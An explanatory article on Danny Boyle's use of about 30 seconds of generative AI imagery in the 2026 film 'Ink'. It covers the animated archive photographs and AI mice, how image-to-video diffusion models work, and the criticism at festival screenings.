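# Danny Boyle's use of AI images in the film "Ink" and the backlash to it

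## What is "Ink", and how does generative AI differ from ordinary visual effects?

"Ink" is a 2026 drama film by the British director Danny Boyle about the relaunch of the London newspaper The Sun under the Australian businessman Rupert Murdoch. In September 2026, Boyle said that the film contains about 30 seconds of AI imagery (Murphy, 2026, *Danny Boyle Used AI for New Film 'Ink'*). The imagery came from generative AI, which is software trained on many examples to produce new images, video, sound or text. Some critics and festivalgoers objected, and the argument soon widened to whether and how film-makers in general should use such software.

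### The film and its makers

British playwright James Graham adapted the screenplay from his stage play of the same name. The play opened at the Almeida Theatre in London in June 2017, moved to the West End that September and reached Broadway in April 2019. Bertie Carvel, who played Murdoch on stage, won an Olivier and a Tony award for the part.

The story begins in 1969 at Rules, the oldest restaurant in London, where Murdoch (Guy Pearce) talks the newspaperman Larry Lamb (Jack O'Connell) into editing his new purchase, The Sun, then a struggling broadsheet that few people took seriously. Lamb hires a staff from around Fleet Street, the old centre of the British press, and sets out to outsell the Daily Mirror. Taylor (2026), in *Danny Boyle’s ‘Ink’ Trailer Sees Jack O’Connell and Guy Pearce Originate Tabloid*, summarises his formula as grisly crime, palace intrigue and casual nudity for working-class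 readers. Claire Foy plays Jules Davies, a fictional reporter based on several real journalists of the time, according to Hibbs (2026), in *Sinners and The Crown stars join Guy Pearce as Rupert Murdoch*.

The darker second half centres on the 1969 abduction of Muriel McKay, whose husband Alick was Murdoch's right-hand man, and on how far a newspaper may go in covering a crime against one of its own. Flickering Myth's *2026 BFI London Film Festival Review* recounts how the case pushes Lamb towards Page 3, the paper's daily photograph of a topless model. Murdoch, Lamb and the McKays are all real people, and Boyle cuts archive footage into the staged scenes. Viewers therefore move between actors and genuine records of the period, which is relevant to the argument over old photographs that move.

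Netflix did not make "Ink", though people often call it a Netflix film and most viewers in the United States will see it as one. The producers were Boyle, Tracey Seaward, Tessa Ross of House Productions and Michael Ellenberg of Media Res, working with StudioCanal, a French film company that handles world sales and the British release. Boyle shot the film in the UK in 2025, according to Film Stories' *Ink*. When he showed the first footage to cinema owners in April 2026, Screen Daily reported that the film was in post-production, the stage after shooting that includes editing, sound and visual effects. *Danny Boyle Thriller 'Ink' Lands at Netflix Ahead of Venice Debut* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that Netflix did not buy the US and Latin American rights until July. By then the film had been in post-production for at least three months, so the rules Netflix sets for its own productions may not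 have governed this one from the start.

La Biennale di Venezia's *Ink*, the official page of the Venice festival, lists the running time as 116 minutes, while HOME's *LFF*, a Manchester arts centre's listing for an October screening, gives 118. Either way, 30 seconds is less than half of one per cent of the film.

### Where and when people could see it

"Ink" opened the Venice film festival, in competition, on Wednesday 2 September 2026, the date announced in La Biennale di Venezia's *Danny Boyle’s Ink is the Opening Film of the Biennale Cinema 2026*. Several reviews carry the same date, probably because critics at large festivals usually see films at separate press screenings. The film then screened at Telluride, a small festival in Colorado (4 to 7 September), and at Toronto (10 to 20 September). Its UK premiere followed in October at the London Film Festival, where the organiser, BFI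 (2026), had given it a gala slot.

"Ink" opens in selected US cinemas on 11 December 2026 and reaches Netflix in the US and Latin America on 8 January 2027, according to *Ink Prints the Legend of Larry Lamb and Rupert Murdoch* (DiLillo, 2026), an article on Netflix's site. It also opens in UK and Irish cinemas on 8 January, as *Skins and Neighbours legends star in chaotic trailer for acclaimed drama* (Cremona, 2026) confirmed in November. As of early December 2026, only festival and preview audiences have seen the film, so everything written about its reception describes critics, festivalgoers and people online reacting to news about it.

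### Boyle and new cameras

Boyle became widely known with "Trainspotting" (1996), about heroin users in Edinburgh, and won the Academy Award for best director with "Slumdog Millionaire" (2008), which also won best picture. He has long used equipment that other directors thought too crude for cinema. He and the cinematographer Anthony Dod Mantle shot most of the horror film "28 Days Later" (2002) on small digital video cameras, when nearly all features used 35mm film. The pictures were rough, but the crew could set up several cameras quickly and film an empty central London in the few minutes at dawn when the police would hold back traffic. For "28 Years Later" (2025), the two men used iPhones for many shots, some on a rig that held 20 phones side by side. "Ink" also has iPhone shots, including, according to Flickering Myth, full-circle pans around the restaurant table in the opening scene.

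The AI images probably reflect the same temperament, since Boyle likes cheap, quick tools and does not mind if they visibly affect the picture. But a phone is still a camera, and somebody has to stand in front of it, in a real place, under some kind of light, whereas generative AI removes that requirement.

### One mouse, three ways

Boyle used AI for some mice in "Ink". If a script calls for a four-second shot of a mouse running across a kitchen floor, the shot needs 96 still pictures, because films normally run at 24 frames a second.

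The crew can film a real mouse. An animal handler brings a few and hides some food on the far side of the set. The cinematographer lights the floor and chooses a lens, and the camera records what happens. The mouse picks its own route and may well stop partway. The director controls the result by preparing the shot beforehand and choosing a take afterwards. Nobody has to create the mouse's shadow, its reflection in the tiles or the way its weight rests on its feet, because the camera records them along with the animal.

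Or artists can build the mouse as computer-generated imagery (CG), meaning images that artists build from digital models, which they shape, light and move themselves. The crew films the empty floor and notes the camera's position and the direction of the light. Then the work passes through several hands:

- A modeller sculpts the body as a mesh of small flat surfaces, and another artist adds the fur.
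- A rigger puts a jointed skeleton inside the body, with controls that work rather like a puppet's strings.
- An animator poses the mouse at chosen frames, perhaps 16 of the 96, and software calculates the positions in between.
- A lighting artist places virtual lamps to match the real kitchen, and a rendering program works out how their light would fall on the fur.
- A compositor lays the mouse over the filmed floor, with a shadow beneath it.

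On a small production, one person may do several of these jobs. The computer does an enormous amount of arithmetic, but on a scene that people have specified. If the director wants the mouse to stop and sniff at frame 40, the animator changes the pose around that frame and can leave the rest alone.

With generative AI, someone types a description of the shot, often adds a still picture of the floor as a starting point, and gets back four seconds of video. A high-definition frame has about two million pixels, so the whole shot has about 200 million. A dozen typed words determine very little of that. The model fills in the rest, including the position of the paws, from patterns it learned from the footage and photographs its developers trained it on. In the basic version of the method, there is no skeleton to adjust or lamp to move, so an operator who wants the mouse to run differently has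 to reword the request or try again, and may get a different mouse. Newer tools give back some control by letting the operator draw a path for the animal, supply a rough clip for the model to follow, or redo one corner of the picture.

Whether a mouse on screen is live, CG or AI-generated, the director has the final say, but the thousands of smaller decisions are made differently. On a live set, they depend on the handler, the cinematographer and the animal. In CG, specialists make them, and each can explain and revise a choice. With generative AI, the operator decides what to ask for, which result to keep and what to repair by hand, but nobody on the production decides most of the details in between. Directing an AI mouse is therefore more like directing a live one than a CG one, since the director waits to see the results and then chooses. But a live take records something that happened,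 while an AI take draws on the work of photographers and camera crews who probably never heard of the film. Much of the dispute over consent stems from this use of their work.

The CG mouse and the AI mouse are both visual effects (VFX), a term for images made or altered after filming by any technique. Generative AI is therefore a newer way of producing visual effects, not an alternative to them, and it is more useful to contrast it with CG and the other established techniques. La Biennale di Venezia credits Jake Green and Sean Power with the visual effects of "Ink", but such a credit doesn't show which technique was used for which shot. The techniques can also be combined. An artist may paint out an AI mouse's fifth leg by hand, or give a generative model a crude CG animation and have it add the fur.

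### Older tools with the same name

"AI" is a much older and looser term than "generative AI", and film-makers have used tools called AI for decades. For the battles in "The Lord of the Rings" (2001–2003), the effects company Weta Digital used a program called Massive, in which each digital soldier reacts to its neighbours according to rules and draws its movements from a library. For "Avengers: Infinity War" (2018), Digital Domain used machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples, to transfer Josh Brolin's expressions to the computer-generated face of the villain Thanos. Effects artists also use machine learning for dull jobs such as cutting an actor out of the background frame by frame or cleaning speckles from a rendered image.

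None of this provoked anything like the reaction to "Ink". One likely reason is that these tools worked on material the production already had, such as a hired actor's performance or a shot the crew had filmed. They were also part of a process in which artists still built the picture.

The shared name causes confusion. In 2023 Paul McCartney said that AI had helped to finish a last Beatles song, and some fans thought a computer had faked John Lennon's voice. McCartney had to explain that nothing in the recording was synthetic. The software, developed for Peter Jackson's documentary "Get Back" (2021), had extracted Lennon's real singing from an old cassette.

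Some uses of AI in the film business produce no images or sound. The BBFC, which gives films their age ratings in Britain, used an AI tool to help classify the whole HBO Max catalogue before the service's UK launch in March 2026. By contrast, the London festival that gave "Ink" its gala also showed an installation that the BFI advertised as an AI-guided digital environment. Readers therefore learn very little from hearing that a production "used AI" unless they also know whether the software invented what appears on screen or only sorted, cleaned or moved something people had made.

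Even that test has borderline cases. An artist who erases a stunt performer's safety wire has to fill in the strip of wall behind it, and recent software can do this with a generative model. The strip is then an AI image by the definition used here, though hardly anyone would object to it. Creating a mouse that never existed is a larger invention, and so is adding movement to a photograph of a real person.

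## Which parts of the film were made with AI, and how did this become known?

Boyle has said that the production used generative AI in "Ink" to animate "a couple of old photographs" and to create mice that run around the newsroom. He did not name the people in the photographs. Reviewers and festivalgoers identified them as Margaret Thatcher, Britain's prime minister from 1979 to 1990, and Ronnie and Reggie Kray, twin brothers who ran a violent gang in London's East End until their arrest in 1968. This became known within a few days of the premiere, first through the end credits and reviews and then from Boyle himself.

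### From the end credits to Telluride

The first disclosure seems to have been in the film itself. GamesRadar+'s *28 Days Later director Danny Boyle admits he used "about 30 seconds" of AI* (2026) reports that the end credits disclose the use of generative AI, and that this caused a stir after the Venice and Telluride screenings. The article does not quote the exact wording of the notice.

Two reviews mentioned AI on 2 September, the day of the Venice premiere. Little White Lies (2026), in *Ink – first-look review*, complained of a "jarring AI-generated Margaret Thatcher" near the end of the film, just before a flash-forward in which Murdoch and Lamb talk again. Crowther (2026), in Hollywood Authentic's *Ink*, described "AI-animated Getty images" mixed in with archive footage. Both critics stated the use of AI as fact without explaining how they knew. They may have recognised the style or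 read the credits. Crowther had evidently watched at least some of the credits, because she was amused to find an adviser on linotype typesetting listed there.

Boyle spoke about AI at the Venice press conference that same day, but the remarks Screen Daily quoted were about his fear that technology companies would replace journalists with it, not about its use in the film.

Three days later, on 5 September, Murphy reported that Boyle had confirmed in a Vanity Fair video interview, recorded at the Telluride festival, that the film used AI. Dark Horizons' *Boyle Confirms AI Maggie Thatcher In "Ink"* (2026) followed a day later, adding that some reviews had already pointed to scenes that seemed to bring old images of Thatcher and the Krays to life. The News International's *Danny Boyle explains how he embraced AI for 'Ink'* (2026) and Film-News.co.uk's *Danny Boyle 'very responsible' about use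 of AI* (2026) mention the same speculation in very similar words. The three articles probably draw on one another or on a common agency report, so they count as one piece of evidence.

A common short version of the story, in which Boyle "admitted" to AI after critics caught him, leaves out the credits. If GamesRadar+ is right, the credits had already disclosed the use of AI, though this was a weak disclosure because few people stay to the end and read closely. *Ink ¦ Film Review* (One Mann's Movies, 2026) says its critic missed the notice at a London press screening in October, even though he knew all about the controversy by then. Zee (2026), in *Ink Review (TIFF 2026)*, had heard about the AI before seeing the film in Toronto, forgot about it, and remembered only when somebody raised it in the question session afterwards.

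### Boyle's answer

GamesRadar+ printed the fullest version of Boyle's comments to Vanity Fair. He called AI "a very useful tool" but said film-makers should use it respectfully and pay actors if they replace them with "AI embodiments". He compared it to animation and described it as part of the "VFX toolbox".

He then said that about 30 seconds of "Ink" used AI. He gave the old photographs as an example and assumed that his listeners had seen the same technique online, where people use AI software to make portraits of dead relatives blink and smile.

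The mice came up as an afterthought. Boyle explained them by recalling "28 Days Later", which opens with activists breaking into a laboratory to free infected chimpanzees. He filmed real chimpanzees for it, and the animal-rights organisation PETA wrote to tell him never to do that again. Boyle said he never had, and that he had since tried to use CG animals. He added that AI is very good at creating animals.

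PETA's letter is a reason not to use live mice on the set, but it doesn't explain why Boyle chose AI over CG. CG mice would also have satisfied PETA's objection, and he said he had been turning to CG for more than 20 years. The AI mice therefore most likely replaced CG mice, not live ones. His remark that AI is good at animals may mean that the results looked better, or that they were faster or cheaper to produce. He did not elaborate, and GamesRadar+ noted that Vanity Fair did not appear to have pressed him on it.

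Boyle also played down his own opinion. In a part of the interview that Dark Horizons quoted, he said that what matters is "what 20-year-olds think about it". He may have meant that young film-makers will decide how the industry uses AI, or that young audiences will decide what they accept. Neither would be a reason for using AI in this film.

Both of his conditions need more examination than he gave them. Whether the production met the condition about pay depends on whose work the AI replaced. It is a separate and partly legal question whether the production treated the people in the photographs respectfully.

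### Which shots, and how sure is the list?

The evidence is strongest for Thatcher. Little White Lies named her on the first day and placed her at a specific point in the film. She clearly fits the story, since The Sun supported her in the 1979 election, when Lamb was its editor. The Dark Horizons headline that Boyle confirmed an AI Thatcher slightly overstates what he said. He confirmed that the film has animated photographs but did not name her.

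There is less evidence that the film used AI for the Krays. Neither of the two reviews from 2 September mentions them. Dark Horizons attributes the observation to unnamed reviews, and the critic at One Mann's Movies heard from someone else that the end titles credit the Kray brothers and "a certain lady", presumably Thatcher, as creations of AI. Still, the two accounts agree, and one picture of the twins plus one of Thatcher would fit Boyle's "couple of old photographs". The Krays were also in the news at the right time, since both were convicted of murder in March 1969, eight months before Murdoch's Sun appeared.

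The film may include other animated photographs. Crowther mentions "Getty images" in the plural and connects them with the paper's early success, well before the late scene in which Little White Lies noticed Thatcher. If both critics are right, these shots appear in at least two parts of the film.

The accounts also differ on how the production made the figures. Boyle spoke of animating photographs, and Crowther wrote "AI-animated". Little White Lies wrote "AI-generated", and the credit, as the London critic heard it, used the word "created". These could describe two different methods. In one, the software starts from a real photographer's picture, which determines the face, the clothes and the initial pose. In the other, it produces a likeness from what it learned from many pictures, without starting from a particular one. The first method is likelier here, because Boyle described it himself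 and Crowther's independent description matches. The word "created" could still fit his account, because a generative model has to produce new frames to animate a photograph, and a credit could fairly describe those frames as created by AI.

The main evidence about the mice is Boyle's statement, which is clear enough. Crowther and Zee call the animals rats, and the London critic had heard that they were "CGI", which may be a loose use of the term or a reference to some CG work on the same shots. But Boyle contrasted CG animals with AI ones when he talked about the mice, so it seems unlikely that he simply confused the two.

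This list depends entirely on what the production chose to mention. Film-makers do not normally announce small repairs, such as erasing a safety wire, even when they use a generative model to make them. Such shots would also be hard to spot. Zee did not notice any AI while watching "Ink", although Little White Lies found the AI Thatcher conspicuous. The film cuts quickly and contains a lot of real archive footage, which probably makes a short AI shot easier to miss.

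### How much is 30 seconds?

Boyle said AI was used for about 30 seconds of the 116-minute film, or roughly 0.4% of its length.

It is less certain what the 30 seconds covers. Boyle's wording at Telluride applies the figure to the photographs, and he adds the mice afterwards. Murphy's report also keeps the two separate, but GamesRadar+ took the figure as the total for both. Boyle's answer in Toronto, as Film-News.co.uk reported it, supports GamesRadar+, because there he gave "about 30 seconds" for the film's use of AI as a whole. The film's pacing also supports that reading. If only two photographs are animated, they would need 15 seconds each to fill half a minute, which is a very long time in a film that moves this fast. GamesRadar+ is probably right, although Boyle may just have repeated a number he had used before.

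Counting another 15 seconds for the mice would raise AI's share of the running time to only 0.65%, and even a full minute of AI would be under 0.9%. If Boyle's account is complete, "Ink" is a conventionally filmed drama with a handful of AI shots, perhaps ten if they last three seconds each, and no AI lead actor or long AI sequence.

Screen time is a poor measure of most other things people want to know, because it doesn't show how much of the picture the AI made. Suppose an AI-generated mouse crosses the newsroom floor in a shot of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. If the mouse fits inside a box of 160 by 80 pixels, the box covers about 0.6% of the frame. If the production filmed the rest, a four-second shot would count as four seconds of AI even though a camera recorded more than 99% of the image. An animated photograph that fills the screen for four seconds would count the same, although the model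 would have produced nearly everything in it except the starting picture.

The figure also doesn't measure how much work went into the shots. An operator might keep the first attempt or discard two hundred, and an artist might then spend days repairing the one they kept. The length of a shot is also a poor guide to its importance. A few seconds of Thatcher just before the two main characters meet for the last time could affect how a viewer understands the ending, while a mouse in the corner of a busy office could be cut without anyone missing it.

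The 30-second figure shows that AI made only a small part of "Ink", but it is of limited use in the ethical argument. Someone who thinks it is wrong to animate a dead person's photograph would object to even three seconds of it.

### What the production has not explained

Boyle's answers at Telluride and in Toronto left several basic facts open:

- He did not name the software. Some developers advertise models trained only on footage they have licensed, while others have trained theirs on material gathered from the internet without asking, so the choice affects how strong the complaint about consent is. The film was in post-production in April 2026 and ready by early September, which suggests a model that was available by that summer.
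- He did not name the people or the company that made the shots. The La Biennale di Venezia page lists no effects company. Boyle's talk of a "VFX toolbox" suggests that the effects team did the work, without proving it.
- He did not identify the photographs. Crowther's mention of Getty Images, an agency that licenses pictures from large news archives, is the best clue. It does not reveal who took them, or whether the licence allowed the production to animate them.
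- He gave no cost, either for the AI shots or for the alternative. Eggert (2026), in Deep Focus Review's *Ink*, called the AI a "financially motivated shortcut". Saving money is a plausible motive, but without figures this is a guess. The bill would have to include licences for the photographs and the wages of whoever chose and corrected the results, as well as the charge for the software.

The largest gap in what is known is why the film used AI at all. For the photographs, Boyle described what the software can do, but not why the film needed it. This puzzled the London critic, who liked "Ink" and thinks the spread of AI is inevitable. He could see the case for using it to show something otherwise impossible, but plenty of films have put Thatcher on screen with a lookalike actress. Boyle may have wanted her to look like part of the archive footage around her, which an actress in a wig would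 not. Or the shots may have been too brief to justify hiring and dressing a performer. Both explanations are conjecture, and they would lead to different judgements, since the first is an artistic reason and the second is mostly convenience.

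## How does AI make an old photograph move?

The makers of "Ink" have not named the software behind its AI shots, but the tools that animate photographs mostly work in the same way, and several developers have published detailed reports on theirs. An effects artist gives a scanned photograph, often with a text instruction, to an image-to-video model, which generates video frames that continue from the photograph. Nearly all current image-to-video models are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a video remains.

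The software generates a new picture of Margaret Thatcher for every frame, using the photograph as a guide, rather than cutting out her mouth and bending it into a smile. People prepare the photograph beforehand and usually have a lot to fix afterwards.

### From the archive to the first frame

Someone first scans the print or negative, paints out dust and scratches, and extends a vertical picture at the sides to fit the wide cinema frame. It also helps to remove creases, because the model may treat a crease across a cheek as part of the face and move it with the skin. Pictures scanned from newsprint consist of tiny dots, which can shimmer once the image moves.

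Most of the detail in a good scan never reaches the model. A 35mm negative scanned at 4,000 dots per inch gives about 21 million pixels. HunyuanVideo 1.5, a model from the Chinese company Tencent, generates video at up to 1,280 by 720 pixels, or about 0.9 million per frame, before a second program enlarges it. Stronger models have appeared since, but most of their developers keep the designs secret. Tencent's *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) gives the dimensions needed to follow a shot through the process.

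A five-second shot at 24 frames a second needs 120 frames. The model makes 121, with the photograph as the first. Each frame has 921,600 pixels, and each pixel takes three numbers, for red, green and blue. The whole clip comes to about 111.5 million pixels, or 334.5 million numbers, which would take a lot of computation to process together.

So a separate network, the encoder, shrinks the material first. Tencent's encoder divides the width and height by 16 and the length in time by four, and stores 32 numbers for each remaining cell. *FrameForge* (2026), a paper on image generation that builds on the same model, specifies that 4f + 1 frames become f + 1 slices. The first frame has a slice to itself, and each later slice covers four frames. In this shot f is 30, so there are 31 slices. Each slice contains 80 by 45 cells, so the whole shot takes 31 × 80 × 45 × 32 numbers, or about 3.57 million,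 which is roughly one ninety-fourth of the original amount.

This compression permanently loses detail, unlike a zip file. *FSVideo* (2026), a report from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, compares several encoders by compressing high-resolution clips and restoring them. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, two encoders that shrink the data 48 times scored 0.88 and 0.89, and one that shrinks it 192 times scored 0.79. Film grain and skin texture tend to degrade early because they are fine and irregular.

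Older models such as Stable Video Diffusion (2023) compressed each frame separately. According to the *Survey of Video Diffusion Models* (2025), systems built on single-frame encoders shortened a video by picking frames at even intervals, regardless of their content, which led to low frame rates and less smooth movement. Developers have since moved to encoders that compress neighbouring frames together.

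### Removing the noise

The model learns from real footage. Tencent collected more than 10 million hours of raw video and kept about 800 million short clips. During training, software compresses a clip, mixes it with random noise, and has the network estimate the change that would turn the noise into the clip. Alibaba's engineers set out this objective for their own model in *Wan* (2025). On one line, it is:

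$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x_0,x_1,c,t}\left\| u\big(t\,x_1+(1-t)\,x_0,\;c,\;t;\;\theta\big)-(x_1-x_0)\right\|^2$$

- x₁ is the compressed version of a real clip.
- x₀ is a block of random noise of the same size.
- t is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mixture. At 0 there is only noise and at 1 only the clip, so t x₁ + (1 − t) x₀ is a partly noisy clip.
- c stands for the conditions. In an image-to-video model these are the text instruction and the photograph.
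- u is the network's estimate, and θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. HunyuanVideo 1.5 has 8.3 billion of them.
- x₁ − x₀ is the correct answer, the change that leads straight from the noise to the clip. Engineers call it the velocity.
- The double bars with the small 2 mean that the software squares the errors and adds them up.
- 𝔼 is the average over many clips, conditions, noise blocks and values of t.
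- ℒ is the resulting total error. Training adjusts θ to make it as small as possible.

For example, suppose one number is 0.8 in the clip and −0.4 in the noise, and t is 0.25. The mixture is then 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.1. The network receives −0.1, along with all the other mixed numbers, and should output 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. If it does, moving the remaining three quarters of the way adds 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.9, which gives 0.8, the value in the clip.

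When an artist uses the finished model, there is no real clip to start from, so all 3.57 million numbers begin as noise. The network estimates a velocity for each number, the software moves the number a short way in that direction, and the process repeats. The model works on all 31 slices at once, so the beginning and end of the shot take shape together. Wan typically takes about 50 steps, as did HunyuanVideo 1.5 in Tencent's speed tests. The FSVideo team writes that commercial use commonly involves models specially trained to need only four to eight steps, and that quality drops sharply below four. Tencent took about 28 seconds to run 50 steps for a 121-frame clip on eight data-centre processors, although that test generated video from text alone. A single high-end gaming card can also generate a clip, but more slowly.

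The model uses the photograph at every step. HunyuanVideo 1.5 places a compressed copy alongside the noise to supply the detail, and a second network adds a more general summary of the picture's contents. Wan adds a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that marks which frames to keep and which to generate. An artist can also use the mask to fix the last frame, so two photographs from the same session could serve as the beginning and end of a movement. The model compresses even the frame it keeps, so what appears on screen is normally a close reconstruction of the photograph.

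The text mainly has to describe movement. For the later stages of its image-to-video training, Tencent wrote captions describing only what changes after the first frame, so "she turns her head slightly and smiles" is more useful than a description of her suit. Many systems run the network twice at each step, with and without the text, and exaggerate the difference between the two results so that the video follows the text more closely.

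The same portrait can produce many different five-second clips, in which the woman blinks, frowns or looks away. While the numbers are still mostly noise, the estimate with the smallest squared error is a blurry average of all these possibilities. Each step then rules some of them out, until one clip is left. The initial noise largely determines which one, so changing only that noise gives the artist a different performance.

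### Decoding, choosing and repairing

A decoder turns the 31 slices back into 121 frames, and this step can add its own flicker. The FSVideo team traced noticeable flicker to decoders that build each frame only from earlier ones, and fixed it by using later frames as well. Tencent's second program then enlarges the frames to 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, 2.25 times as many pixels as before. The eyelashes and pores viewers see may therefore come as much from the enlargement as from the photograph.

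The artist then has to choose among the clips. In *Seedance 2.0* (2026), a report on its own video model, ByteDance scored clips from six models from 1 to 5, counting 3 or higher as usable and 4 or higher as satisfactory. For motion, 98% of Seedance 2.0's clips were usable and 67% satisfactory, compared with 83% and 28% for its rival Kling 3.0, and 67% and 7% for Google's Veo 3.1. The ranking deserves some suspicion because ByteDance was grading its own product, and the clips were made from text rather than photographs. The drop from usable to satisfactory is more interesting for film-makers. If 28% of attempts succeed, an artist needs three or four on average to get one with good movement. At 7%, it takes about 15, and a clip that moves well may still have the wrong face.

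In Tencent's comparison, the team ran each of 300 still images through several models, once per model, and more than 100 assessors compared the resulting clips in pairs. They judged both clips bad in 18% to 27% of the comparisons, depending on the rival model, and both good in only 3% to 6%. Those models dated from 2025 and later ones are better, but a production would still be unwise to budget for a single attempt.

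The chosen clip rarely matches the film around it. Real film has a new random grain pattern in every frame, but a model may freeze the photograph's grain onto the skin, smear it as the head turns, or remove it. Tencent screened its training clips for sharpness and visual noise, so its training data probably included little that resembled a grainy press picture from 1969. An artist can clean the clip and add new grain. The artist also needs to match the colour and contrast, and sometimes the frame rate. Alibaba trained Wan on clips at 16 frames a second, and a clip at that rate needs one extra frame for every two to reach 24. The shots in "Ink" appear beside archive footage, so they may also have needed some of its wobble and softness.

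### What the photograph leaves out

In the example above, the photograph accounts for one slice of the 31. The model has to generate the other 30, and much of the information they need is missing from the photograph. A portrait taken from the front doesn't show the profile, a closed mouth hides the teeth, and a picture of a man standing on a pavement shows little about how he walks. The model fills these gaps with whatever its training makes likely. The result may look entirely natural and still be wrong for the person. Newsreels show how Thatcher turned her head, for example, but a model working from a still doesn't have that information.

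*FaithfulFaces* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) attributes many failures to this lack of information. Existing methods rely on one reference picture that shows the face from one angle, so the face distorts when the head turns or something covers it. In the paper's example of a person boxing, two open models and the commercial model Kling all visibly damaged the face. Extra photographs should help. Seedance 2.0 accepts up to nine images at once, and nine good ones of Thatcher would be easy to find because she was photographed so often.

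Researchers use the term "identity drift" for a subject's gradual change into somebody else. In the *Slot-ID* (2026) tests, one model made faces more generic, and another lost the likeness during strong action or camera movement. Some models have the opposite fault, pose locking, in which the subject stays in the pose of the reference picture. *ARGUS* (2026) reports drifting side views, unstable geometry and over-smoothed skin when the head turns a long way. Teeth and hands go wrong for a related reason. They are small, have many similar parts and keep disappearing from view, so the model may draw them differently when they reappear.

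*KeyID*, a paper from August 2026, measures how well AI-generated video preserves a person's face. Its method drafts a video and then corrects the face in a few selected frames. On two measures of facial similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, it scored 0.633 and 0.630, while the strongest earlier method scored about 0.49 and 0.47. Unrelated faces usually score near zero on such scales, and two real photographs of the same person seldom score close to 1 because the light and angle differ. A score of 0.63 therefore suggests a recognisable likeness, though perhaps not one that would satisfy people who watched Thatcher on the news for eleven years. Methods like KeyID also place the person in a new scene. Animating a photograph is easier, because the shot begins with the right face and has to keep it for only a few seconds.

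*HumanScore* (2026), a study by researchers at Stanford and Peking University, tested 13 models by having them generate videos of people doing 51 kinds of movement. The researchers reconstructed the skeleton in each video and looked for impossible anatomy, joints and speeds. Real videos scored 96.2 out of 100, while the models scored between 74.8 and 92.6 and did worse as the movements got harder. One model produced an elbow that bent the wrong way, and another duplicated limbs during a cartwheel. The study used text prompts rather than images, and it didn't include Seedance 2.0, which ByteDance rated at 3.75 out of 5 for motion, up from 2.39 for the previous version. ByteDance still lists small deformations, visual noise and lip-sync errors among the new model's faults.

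Most of these faults are unlikely to appear in a modest shot, such as one where the subject faces the camera, keeps her mouth closed and turns her head a few degrees for three seconds. Wan's training also favours small movements, because Alibaba's team found that the model learned poorly from clips whose first frame looked very different from the rest, and dropped them. Little White Lies nevertheless found the Thatcher in "Ink" jarring. That could be because of a visible fault, or because it is odd to see a familiar photograph move at all.

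### Older ways to get a similar shot

Film-makers have put dead or unavailable people on screen for a long time, and each of the older methods is still in use.

| Technique | What it needs | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| AI-animated photograph | One good photograph, repeated attempts, repairs by hand | New expressions and small movements, with guesses wherever the photograph has no information |
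| Moving layers cut from the photograph | One sharp photograph, and an artist to cut out the figures and paint the background behind them | A slow camera move with a sense of depth, but frozen faces |
| CG head | Pictures from many angles, several specialists, usually an actor to drive the expressions | Any angle, lighting or line of dialogue, with precise changes on request |
| Lookalike actor | Casting, make-up, costume, a set and filming time | A full performance, which viewers know to be a performance |
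| Licensed archive film | Surviving footage in usable condition, and a licence | What the person actually did in front of that camera |

The technique most similar to the AI shot is moving layers. The documentary "The Kid Stays in the Picture" (2002) made it fashionable, and a competent artist can finish a simple example in a day or so. The technique adds very little to the photograph beyond the strip of background behind each figure, so it could make Thatcher drift past the camera but could not make her blink.

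A computer-generated head can do far more, but it takes far more effort to make. For "Rogue One" (2016), artists built a digital face of Peter Cushing, who had died in 1994, and placed it over the performance of another actor, Guy Henry. Many viewers still found the result slightly waxy. Few productions would pay for such a head for only a few seconds of footage.

The film could have used an actor or archive footage to show Thatcher. Gillian Anderson played her in "The Crown", and there are many hours of television footage of her. There is much less footage of the Krays, but Tom Hardy played both twins in "Legend" (2015). AI has a clear technical advantage over these methods only if the director wants to make a particular photograph move while keeping its light and grain.

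### Why mice are easier

The mice in the newsroom avoid the worst of these difficulties. Viewers don't know what a particular mouse should look like, so if its fur changes colour between two shots, they will assume it is a different mouse. Fur also covers the joints, so a leg that bends in the wrong place is much harder to see than a person's backward elbow.

HunyuanVideo has very little room to record where a running mouse's paws go, and it may well get them wrong. The model divides a video into slices of 3,600 cells each. A mouse in a box of 160 by 80 pixels on a 1,920-by-1,080 screen takes up only about 22 of those cells, while a face that fills a third of the frame takes up 1,200. Each slice also covers four frames, or a sixth of a second, and a running mouse can complete a whole stride in that time.

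But the audience can't see these small animals clearly either. At 24 frames a second, even a real mouse's stride would appear in only a few blurred frames, and viewers are usually watching the actors. Artists can make the animal more convincing by generating it at a larger size against a plain background, then shrinking it into the filmed shot and adding a shadow by hand. Boyle's remark that AI is very good for animals is quite plausible for creatures like these. A close-up of a mouse sitting up and eating a biscuit would be much harder, because viewers would have time to notice errors such as the wrong number of toes.

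## Who objected, and what were their arguments?

The documented objections to the AI images in "Ink" come from part of one audience in Toronto and a handful of critics and entertainment journalists. Some found the shots pointless or ugly, some worried that small uses of AI lead to larger ones, and others thought AI was especially out of place in a film about the failings of the press.

### The question session in Toronto

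The best-documented protest happened on Tuesday 15 September 2026, after a screening at the Toronto festival. Boyle was on stage with Pearce and O'Connell when an audience member asked about his use of AI. According to The Canadian Press' *Director Danny Boyle defends use of AI in new film 'Ink'* (2026), he replied that he had used it for about 30 seconds and had tried to "make sure that no actors were out of work because of it". He added that he would always employ actors if he were going to use a bit of AI. Piwoński (2026), in *Na festiwalu w Toronto Danny Boyle został mocno skrytykowany*, a Polish report of the session, also quotes him describing AI as one of the tools used in visual effects.

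Some people jeered. Boyle said the place of AI in society and in his own profession was too big and complicated a question for that session, though people would have to discuss it further. As he finished, somebody shouted that he should never use AI in a film again. The festival employee moderating the session then ended it.

Zee, who was in the room, remembered the shout as "I love you but never do that shit again". Piwoński's report, which draws on the film site World of Reel, includes only the second half, which makes a disappointed admirer sound hostile. Zee thought the session ended abruptly. Neither Zee nor The Canadian Press says why the moderator ended it then. It may have been because of the shout, or the session may have run out of time.

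Zee also felt that Boyle had partly avoided the question, which is fair. Boyle gave a straight answer about how much AI he had used, but the rest of his defence was about actors. The shots he had described at Telluride involved photographs and mice, so effects artists would be the more obvious people to worry about. The Canadian Press noted that he didn't explain why he had needed AI at all. Still, a few minutes after a festival screening is not enough time to resolve questions about the industry's future.

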